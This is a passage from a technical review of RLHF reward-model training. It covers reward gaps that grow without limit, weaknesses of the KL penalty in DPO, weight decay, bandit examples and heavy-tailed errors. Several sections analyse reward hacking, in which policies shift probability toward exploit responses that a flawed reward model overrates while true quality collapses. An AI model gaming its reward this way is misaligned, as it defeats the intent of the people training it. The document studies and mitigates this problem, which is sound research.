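For a single pair, the theorem gives the same logarithmic growth as the equation d + e^d = 1 + ct. With several pairs, the gaps also depend on the angles between the difference vectors. Two pairs might have representation distances of 10 and 1, for example. If their difference vectors are perpendicular, the gaps grow independently, and the first eventually exceeds the second by a constant log 100, about 4.6. If the vectors point the same way, the hidden states alone keep the first gap at ten times the second, so when the second is 7, the first is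 70.

### Rising validation loss with steady accuracy

The loss on held-out pairs usually behaves differently. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of them correctly, and all its gaps have the same size. The table shows how the loss changes when training widens these gaps without changing any ranking.

| Size of every gap | Confidence in each ranking | Share ranked correctly | Average held-out loss |
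|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 70% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 70% | 1.22 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 70% | 2.40 |

The loss on correctly ranked pairs soon gets close to zero, while the loss on a misranked pair rises by about one for each extra unit of gap. Soudry and colleagues prove more generally that if the maximum-margin direction misranks even one held-out example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t.

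Soudry and colleagues also observed the effect in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of validation images misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that developers should decide when to stop training by the error rate instead of the validation loss, because the rising loss mostly reflects longer weights.

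This advice is reasonable for an image classifier that only has to name the most likely class. It also suits a reward model for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to get the ranking right but does not have to predict accurate probabilities. For training a policy with a KL penalty, however, the length of the weights matters, because wider reward gaps make the penalty relatively weaker even when accuracy is steady.

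Wu and colleagues challenge the advice on accuracy too, at least for noisy labels. They study linear logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and more dimensions than examples, where the true label probabilities are not all 0 or 1. If training stops at the best moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a fixed positive level.

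Accuracy can also get worse. For a class of these problems in which only a few directions carry the signal, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier fitting every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best achievable error rate, while stopping training at the right time requires only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error rate on new data worsened once training had fitted all the labels. The stopping time in the proofs depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so developers would have to estimate when to stop from held-out data.

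The two papers are consistent. Accuracy in the CIFAR-10 run could improve because the labels were mostly right, whereas preference labels are far noisier by the estimates *ROPO* cites. A rising validation loss is therefore a more serious warning for reward models than Soudry and colleagues suggest.

### Other optimisers, deeper networks and a single pass

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and fixed features, but real reward models meet neither assumption. Developers normally use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. When Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam on a small dataset for two million epochs, it classified every example correctly but did not settle on the maximum-margin direction. Adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the direction.

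The optimiser affects which ranking the model learns, but it doesn't keep the gaps finite. The loss on a pair approaches zero only if its gap goes to infinity, so any method that drives the training loss to zero must widen every gap without limit.

The mathematics is harder when the hidden states also change. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to a deep network in which only one layer is training and the pattern of active units has stopped changing. In 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a broader version for homogeneous networks, where multiplying every weight by k multiplies the output by k^L. Here L is a fixed number, often the number of layers. If the score has this property, so does the gap, because both scores come from the same weights.

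Their result applies once the loss is low enough, at which point the network already ranks every pair correctly. The weights then grow to infinity and the loss goes to zero. Any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though it need not give the largest possible margin. The weights grow as (log t)^(1/L), more slowly than in the linear case, but the gap scales with their L-th power, so it still grows roughly as log t. This agrees with the earlier example of a gap that is the product of two trainable numbers.

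Components such as softmax attention and normalisation layers make transformers non-homogeneous, so the theorem is a guide to what might happen with them, not a proof.

Training for a single pass changes the analysis more than either of these complications. The theorems describe repeated passes over a fixed set of pairs. In a single pass, each pair is a fresh draw from the population of prompts, responses and annotators, so the updates follow the gradient of the population loss on average. If annotators sometimes disagree about similar pairs, infinite gaps do not minimize this loss. Repeating the data removes this protection against divergence, because the model can then learn each label separately.

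### When learned gaps approach the true ones

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained with the pairwise logistic loss can recover the true reward gaps as the number of comparisons n grows. The scores are then correct up to an additive constant. This result is compatible with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which concerns the same loss, because the two rest on different assumptions.

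The consistency proof assumes that a known, fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 (here d is the dimension, not the gap), and that the true reward is a smooth function of that list. It also assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with choice probabilities that are rarely close to 0 or 1. The reward model must be a network in which most weights are zero and none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and training must bring its loss close to the lowest that any such network can reach.

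Two of these conditions directly prevent reward gaps from growing without limit. One bounds the weights, which also bounds the scores for any network of a given size. The other is that the number of non-zero weights grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the network can't memorise every label. A language model with billions of adjustable weights, trained on a few hundred thousand comparisons, is in the opposite situation.

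The guaranteed rate also depends heavily on the dimension. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the error bound on the predicted probabilities shrinks as

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness of the true reward and α measures how rare extreme probabilities are. (This β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) Take β = 2 and α = 1. With 10 dimensions, halving the bound requires about 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 dimensions, it requires about 2^1025 times as many. Real embeddings may have far fewer dimensions that matter for preferences, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

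Reward gaps can be inaccurate even when the predicted probabilities are accurate. Sun and colleagues convert an error in probability into an error in the gap by dividing by p(1 − p), where p is close to the true preference probability. This divisor is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same error in probability produces a much larger error in a wide gap. For this reason, they recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality. The consistency result therefore supports using the Bradley–Terry loss for mid-range probabilities, but provides the least assurance about the very wide gaps that cause concern.

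### Infinite gaps and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting point even when the reward model is wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty fails to do this when reward gaps are infinite.

The argument uses the exact solution to the policy's objective. For a reward r, a starting policy π₀ and a KL coefficient β, the best policy is

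π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this back into the objective shows why. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are identical. For two responses with a reward gap d, the solution implies

π*(y_l) / π*(y_w) = (π₀(y_l) / π₀(y_w)) × exp(−d/β).

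If every annotator prefers y_w, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then never produces the rejected response, however large the KL penalty coefficient β, because the penalty for abandoning a response is finite. For example, if the starting policy picks each response half of the time, always choosing the preferred one incurs a penalty of only β log 2, which an infinite reward gap outweighs.

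Preference datasets usually record unanimous preferences, even though true unanimity is rare. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that datasets commonly contain just two responses per prompt, which is enough to make the reward gap grow to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly note that when 80% of people share a preference, an estimate based on only a few recorded votes can easily be 100%.

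#### The same loss without a reward model

The argument applies with most force to direct preference optimisation. The paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), identified a correspondence between policies and reward functions that makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Solving the equation for π* for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. Inserting this gap into the pairwise logistic loss produces the DPO loss,

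−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))).

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. They have to assume a minimum exists because otherwise some rewards would be infinite.

On separable data, the coefficient β therefore protects much less than its role in the derivation suggests. It sets how far the policy must move to widen the gap by one unit, but it doesn't limit the gap. A larger β can slow the policy's departure from its starting point without changing where it ends up. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found this at every β they tried in a three-armed bandit experiment in the same paper.

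#### Why reward models may escape

The same paper suggests that the two-stage method may be safer in practice because developers regularise reward models and stop training early. The models therefore underfit, their gaps stay finite, and the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, though developers can also stop DPO early.

Gaps grow only logarithmically, which partly supports this reply. A pair with constant sensitivity reaches a gap of only 9.2 after 10,000 units of training. If the two responses start out equally likely and β = 5, the resulting policy would still choose the rejected one about 14% of the time. If the gap were infinite, the policy would never choose the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

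But a finite gap can still be unsafe if it is large relative to β. At β = 0.1, even the correct gap of 1.1 for a preference that 75% of annotators share gives odds of 59,000 to 1. With underfitting, developers can still restrain the policy by raising β, but they have to choose a β that fits the scale of the scores.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, whose squared loss has a finite target gap, as a remedy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses. The policy can keep that ratio while moving probability to or from responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example with three possible responses, of which the data compare only two. Infinitely many policies minimise the loss in this example,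 and they differ in how often they produce the third response.

### How weight decay restores a minimum

The simplest way to give the loss a finite minimum on separable data is to penalise large weights. Standard weight decay adds (λ/2)‖u‖² to the average loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Beyond some point, widening the gaps increases the penalty by more than it reduces the average loss.

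When all the head's weights are zero, every gap is zero, so the average loss is log 2 and the penalty is zero. Any weights that match or lower this total have a penalty of at most log 2, and therefore a length of at most √(2 log 2 / λ), so a minimum exists within this distance of zero. For a linear head the minimum is unique, because the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. A deep network with a penalty on all its weights has a finite minimum for the same reason, though it may have more than one.

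For a single pair with squared representation distance c, setting the gradient to zero gives

d(1 + e^d) = c/λ.

The next table compares this gap with the one that training without weight decay reaches after an amount of training t = 1/λ.

| c/λ | Gap at the minimum with weight decay | Gap without weight decay at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

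The two columns are similar because early stopping and weight decay restrain the weights in related ways. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any smooth convex loss and with t = 1/λ, the weight vectors from the two methods point within 45 degrees of each other, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other.

The table also shows that weight decay controls the size of a gap only crudely. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker roughly doubles the gap, from 3.4 to 7.2. Because c differs between pairs, the same λ allows a wider gap for pairs whose hidden states are far apart than for pairs whose hidden states are close, regardless of how strongly people prefer one response.

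A finite minimum has little influence on a run that ends long before reaching it. Many developers use AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, or only about 0.5% over 5,000 steps. In such a run, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the reward gaps far more than weight decay does.

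## Small solvable cases: from a bad gap to a bad policy

Very wide reward gaps might cause overoptimisation by themselves, or they might only magnify mistakes in how a reward model ranks responses. Cases with two or three possible responses help separate these explanations, because we can calculate exactly the policy that maximises the training objective.

### Score scale and the KL penalty

The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on scores only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every score by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. If a reward model's gaps double during training and β stays the same, the penalty is in effect halved. For two responses with a reward gap d, optimisation multiplies the starting odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by exp(d/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, uses this result to trace reward hacking to pairs that the proxy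 reward ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose the starting policy gives a bad response 1% of the time, all its other responses are equally good, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad one d higher than the others. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the bad response at β = 1, both in this case and for two rarer bad responses.

| Wrong gap d | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0.01% | Starts at 0.0001% |
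|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 97% | 23% | 0.3% |

With β = 4, a gap of 8 would do as much damage as a gap of 2 does with β = 1. If the gaps had the right sign, widening them would help. With β = 1, the response that starts at 1% probability would fall to 0.14% at a gap of 2 and to 0.0003% at a gap of 8.

Adding a third response is enough to make gold reward rise and then fall, as is typical of overoptimisation. In this example, the starting policy produces a good response 49.5% of the time, a mediocre one 49.5% of the time, and an exploit 1% of the time. Their gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. The next table shows the effect of multiplying the reward model's scores by k while keeping β at 1. It gives the average proxy reward in the original units, before multiplying by k.

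| Multiplier k | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 78% | 11% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 69% | 3% | 28% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 47% | 1% | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |

The gold reward peaks at about 0.69 near k = 1.5. The reward model makes the same ranking error in every row, but at small scales the benefit of preferring good responses to mediocre ones outweighs the harm from that error.

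In general, as 1/β increases, the average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards under the current optimal policy. In the example, this covariance turns negative near k = 1.5, once most of the remaining variation is between the good response and the exploit. If the proxy ranks every response correctly, the covariance can't be negative, however unevenly training has stretched the gaps. So at the KL-penalised optimum, wide gaps cause overoptimisation only if there is a ranking error, and their size determines how much damage that error does at a given β.

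### Rare responses in a finite training run

The optimum is the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough. Policy gradient methods, which most developers use to train language models on rewards, can take a very long time to reach it when a response is rare, because they weight each response's contribution to the update by its current probability.

In the two-response example with no KL penalty, one adjustable logit per response and exact gradients, raising the bad response's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 54/d units of training, where d is the reward gap. Doubling the gap therefore halves the time. Starting from 0.01% takes about 5,000/d, roughly 93 times as long, so in a short run the starting probability can matter more than the gap.

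Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a more general result for a single prompt and a simple class of policies. If two reward functions disagree only on responses that start out improbable enough, training on either one for a fixed time produces nearly the same policy. Doubling the largest disagreement halves the permitted starting probability, and lengthening the run shrinks it exponentially, so the result doesn't cover disagreements of unlimited size or runs of unlimited length.

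Some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful. Shang and colleagues show that a response scoring below the policy's initial average usually attracts no probability, so misranking two such responses rarely matters. Underrating a mediocre response can help, since the policy might otherwise settle on it for a long time before finding a better one.

### Methods that ignore the scale

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. The proofs in *Whether or Where?* (2026) also use only the ranking, so the results hold under any transformation that preserves the order. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that a policy's win rate against the starting policy depends on the reward only through where each response ranks among the starting policy's responses, which is called the calibrated reward.

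In the 1% example, best-of-n chooses the bad response whenever it appears among the n samples. This happens 15% of the time for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256, whether the wrong gap is 0.1 or 8. The winner's score is on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile, which is about the 94th percentile for n = 16. As n grows, the result depends more on the responses the reward model scores highest, so a model that is accurate on most responses can still fail if it misjudges those few.

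Some reinforcement learning methods also cancel the scale of the rewards. Standard GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one response in a group of eight is wrongly favoured and the other seven tie, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, for any positive gap. Because of this normalisation, multiplying all the scores by k no longer weakens the KL penalty.

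The drawback of this protection is that tiny reward differences count as much as large ones. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in groups of two the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. A wrong gap of 0.01 then has the same effect as a wrong gap of 10. In very large groups, the method in effect maximises average reward divided by the reward's standard deviation, so the relative sizes of reward differences still matter.

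Dividing by the standard deviation also doesn't correct uneven growth. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. If training inflates the top score to 12, the mean rises to 4.5 and the response scoring 3 goes from above the mean to below it, although the ranking hasn't changed. If the reward model instead gives the worst response a 12, the mean becomes 5.25 and the update pushes down all three better responses.

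Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often results from flipped advantage signs. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the scores matters again. In a summarisation task, the proxy's signs disagreed with those of a gold reward model increasingly often during training. Their remedy gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's linear head, and reverses the most fragile ones. It kept the error rate lower, but the gold reward still collapsed at a very small KL coefficient of 0.001.

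### Three arms and one misleading comparison

So far, we have assumed that some reward gaps are wrong. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show how the pairwise logistic loss can produce wrong gaps from uncorrupted preference data. They reduce RLHF to a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a policy chooses among a few options called arms. Each arm is a possible response to a single prompt, and the reward model is a table with a separately adjustable score for each arm.

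Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3.

The thousand comparisons put the fitted gap between arms 1 and 2 at about 1, give or take 0.07. Arm 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, it has no losses, so Ford's condition fails and the loss keeps falling as arm 3's score rises. The fitted gap between arms 3 and 1 is then infinite and has the wrong sign. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always picks arm 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

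In the other 73% of cases, the fitted gap is also infinite but has the right sign, so the policy picks the right arm. The expected loss on new comparisons is still infinite, because arm 3 would sometimes win. As in the earlier examples, an infinite gap makes the reward model's predictions bad whatever its sign, but it makes the policy bad only when the sign is wrong.

The size of the gap still determines how much harm a wrong sign does. If arm 3 led arm 1 by only 1 and the starting policy were uniform over the three arms, the optimal policy at β = 1 would still pick arm 1 about a quarter of the time. With an infinite gap, it would never pick arm 1 at any finite β.

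#### A guarantee of failure

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward's expected loss on new data exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount. A corollary is that, with the same probability, the fully optimised policy loses at least 1 in true reward, which is the full difference between the best and worst arms.

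In the proof, each of the n comparisons involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise arms 1 and 2. The chance of exactly one comparison between arms 1 and 3 is

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

which is at least 0.36. The chance that arm 3 wins it is at least 0.26, and the product is about 0.09.

More data doesn't help in this construction, because arm 3's share of the comparisons shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones, as Zhu and colleagues also note. Adding other rarely compared arms makes failure more likely. With 20 such arms, the chance that at least one wins a single misleading comparison is nearly 90%.

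Preference datasets for language models resemble the bad case, but a language model, unlike a table, can use similar pairs to learn that an unusual vote was a mistake. The bandit example shows what happens when the model memorises the vote instead.

### Why one gradient step is safer than convergence

The infinite gap appears only if training runs to convergence. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all arms start with the same score, one step of gradient descent ranks them by wins minus losses. When the lone comparison is misleading, arm 1 has about 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461, while arm 3 has a balance of +1. After one step, arm 1, the correct choice, is therefore far ahead.

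Arm 1 stays ahead of arm 3 for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.01 on the average loss, the gap between arms 1 and 2 comes close to its final value within about 1,000 steps. The lone comparison is only about a thousandth of the average loss, so arm 3 takes about 60,000 steps to overtake arm 1. Between those two points, the reward model has learned what the data support, and the lone comparison hasn't yet put arm 3 above arm 1.

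Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why developers get good results from training reward models for only one or two passes. The analogy is loose, since one pass over a preference dataset contains many gradient steps. A single step also has the flaw of favouring arms that annotators compared often. An arm with 550 wins and 450 losses has a balance of +100, so it outranks an arm that wins all ten of its comparisons, which has a balance of +10.

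### Pessimistic estimates

Another approach, pessimistic estimation, subtracts a margin of error from each arm's fitted reward. The margin is wider for arms with fewer comparisons, so an arm has to do well repeatedly before the policy prefers it. The same three authors proved in an earlier paper that the resulting policy approaches the best one as the data grow, provided that the best arm appears in enough of the comparisons and the fitted rewards stay within a fixed bound.

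The bound is essential in the three-armed example because subtracting a finite margin from an infinite reward leaves it infinite. Neural reward models usually have no bound, and Zhu and colleagues add that estimating these models' margins of error is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversary instead of explicit margins. The policy has to do well under a reward model chosen to minimise a weighted sum of the preference loss and the reward that this policy would receive. The adversary can therefore lower a response's reward wherever doing so raises the preference loss only slightly. In the three-armed example, the lone comparison contributes at most 1/n to the slope of the average loss. If the reward term has a weight above 1/n, the adversary can lower arm 3's reward without limit, and the policy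 avoids that arm.

For language models, this method reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that imitates good responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that the KL coefficient in DPO changes only the size of each pair's gradient, whereas the imitation term also changes its direction. This helps with the earlier problem of a third response that is never compared in the data. In their example, DPO alone does not determine that response's probability, but with the imitation term the policy always gives the preferred response.

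*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports one set of experiments in which policies did not need the KL penalty if they were trained on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. When policies were trained on the original reward model, those without the penalty did much worse than those with it.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose changes the labels instead of the rewards. Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) starts with the recorded choices. After each pass over the data, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

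new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × σ(d),

where γ sets how fast the labels change. For example, if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6 and γ is 0.7, the label falls from 1 to 0.72. The pair's target gap falls from infinity to about 0.94.

The method depends on how fast the scores change relative to the labels. For a pair that annotators have compared many times, the scores change quickly, and the gap gets close to the true one before the labels have changed much. For a pair compared only once, the scores barely change, so the prediction stays near one half and the label falls toward it. The loss then stops favoring a wide gap before one has formed.

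#### Results in the bandit and in language models

Zhu and colleagues tested IDS on larger versions of the hard bandit, with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 arms. The loss on new comparisons eventually rose under ordinary training and pessimistic estimation, but under IDS it kept falling until it converged. When they weakened the KL penalty, the IDS policy reached the best possible reward, while the other two overoptimised. They attribute the failure of pessimistic estimation to the unbounded rewards. The evidence is weak because they ran only one random seed and the result depends heavily on which comparisons the sample contains.

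They also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss under IDS continued to fall. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy on the learned rewards. The gold reward began to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with IDS.

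The comparison is fairer than it might seem, because for both methods they used the version of the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary reward models had already benefited from early stopping. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in gold reward. Reward models that differ little on held-out pairs can therefore differ more on the responses that an optimised policy produces.

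#### Where the method comes to rest

In the equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse IDS, the only resting point is a gap of zero and a label of one half, even for pairs with abundant data. On this analysis, training for too long would erase everything the reward model had learned, so IDS, like ordinary training, depends on stopping in time. In their language-model experiments, they restored the best version of the reward model after every pass.

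These equations simplify the algorithm by giving opposing votes mirror-image labels. In the algorithm as they state it, every label moves towards the model's prediction, so training can also come to rest at a gap other than zero. For a lone comparison, the resting gap satisfies

d(1 + e^d) = ρ,

where ρ is the speed at which the scores respond divided by the speed at which the labels change. This is the same equation as for weight decay, with ρ in place of c/λ. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the gap stops at about 0.05. On either account, the final gaps depend on a setting that developers have to choose, whether it is the stopping time or the ratio of the two speeds.

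Zhu and colleagues also describe a second version that does have a resting point at the true rewards. In preliminary experiments it overfitted and performed worse than the first, so good behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to performance on finite data.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail when every gap is finite, if a few responses have extremely large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They classify errors by how fast the probability of an extreme value declines. The decline is at least exponential in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slower than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

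Their central theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these scores is at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

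(c/t) log(c / (t × P(score > t))).

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the share of scores above 1,000 to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the share above one million to one in a million adds the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the probability is e^(−t) instead, raising the share above a high threshold t to 1/t adds about 1 to the average reward, and the KL divergence stays near 1 however high the threshold is.

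The policy earns this reward by producing very rare responses with huge errors, so its true utility may not improve on the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual formula for the optimal policy can't be used here because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β.

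Selecting by rank doesn't solve the problem either. If the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail, responses above a very high proxy threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones. Compressing the scores into a fixed range would let the KL penalty work again, but it wouldn't change the ranking.

#### When the penalty protects

For light-tailed rewards, a limit on the KL divergence limits the average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

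Independence is a strong assumption, and one of their examples shows why it matters. Utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but its standard deviation is 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and the error is exactly zero otherwise. Nearly all the responses with the highest proxy scores then have mediocre utility and large errors, even though neither utility nor error is heavy-tailed.

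#### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were also roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A search for unusually high-scoring inputs found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a low KL divergence. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

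These results are consistent with light tails but inconclusive, because the tests measured rewards rather than errors and the search covered a tiny part of all possible inputs. Other researchers had found overoptimisation in reward models, which light-tailed errors independent of utility would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

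Zhang, Li and colleagues agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. Under the sixth power, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 64 and 729. The order stays the same, so the reward model makes the same ranking errors as before.

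With a KL penalty and heavy tails, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more severely, it usually rose and levelled off. This is direct evidence that the gaps between scores matter even when the ranking stays fixed. The experiment used GRPO, which in its standard form cancels any scale factor shared by all the scores, so the collapse is more likely to come from uneven stretching of the scores than from their overall size.

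## Measurements inside reward models during training

In a reward model with a linear head, the gap on a pair is the product of three factors:

d = ‖u‖ × ‖h_w − h_l‖ × cos ψ.

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the head's weight vector, ‖h_w − h_l‖ is the representation distance, and ψ is the angle between the head and the difference vector h_w − h_l. Training can widen a gap by lengthening the head, moving the two hidden states apart, or reducing ψ. The theorem on separable data assumes a fixed representation distance, but the distance can change when the whole network trains. Two research groups have measured how it changes, and each tested its explanation by modifying the loss.

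### Which factor grows

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for one pass over 51,200 preference pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, written by a pool of 17 language models. They used ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, as the gold reward to label the better response in each pair.

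The head started with random weights and a length of about 1, and its length was still close to 1 after training in four runs with each of four base models. The average representation distance, however, rose throughout the pass. The spread of distances also widened, with a growing tail of pairs whose hidden states were much further apart than usual.

Hong and colleagues explain the steady head by the two factors in its gradient. Early in training the error weight is large but the representation distance is small, and later the reverse is true. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. With 128 pairs in a batch, the pass took only 400 updates, and the learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models peaked at 0.000003. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If these runs used Adam, no weight in the head could have moved by much more than 0.0006, which limits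 the change in the head's length to about 0.03. Even so, a small turn of the head can matter, because moving it by 0.03 towards a difference vector of length 20 adds 0.6 to that pair's gap while hardly changing the head's length.

The growing distance is the more informative finding because it shows that the network moves hidden states apart to fit the labels. Distance alone doesn't determine the size of the reward gaps, which also depends on the angle ψ.

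Hong and colleagues argue that uneven hidden-state lengths, ‖h‖, are the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar data. They found that these lengths shifted between training data and new data under the ordinary loss. The shifts are small, however. The plotted lengths run from about 174 to 186 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from about 91 to 93 for the Llama model of the same size. During later policy training, the Qwen model gave average scores of roughly 1 to 3. Scores of this size depend far more on small changes in the hidden state's direction than on its length. For example, a hidden state of length 180 that gives a score of 2 is almost perpendicular to the head, with a cosine of about 0.01. Making it 7% longer at the same angle would raise the score only to 2.14.

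### Responses from unfamiliar models

To see where the reward models failed, Hong and colleagues tested them on four kinds of unseen data. The first used the two remaining responses to each training prompt. The second used new prompts with responses from the same 17 models. The third used the training prompts with responses from four newer models outside the pool, and the fourth used new prompts with responses from those four models.

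They scored the last three tests by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the ordinary loss, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 on new prompts with new response models, which correspond to ranking about 85% and about 79% of pairs correctly. The same reward model ranked 85% of the unused pairs from its training prompts correctly, so its accuracy fell only when the response models were also new.

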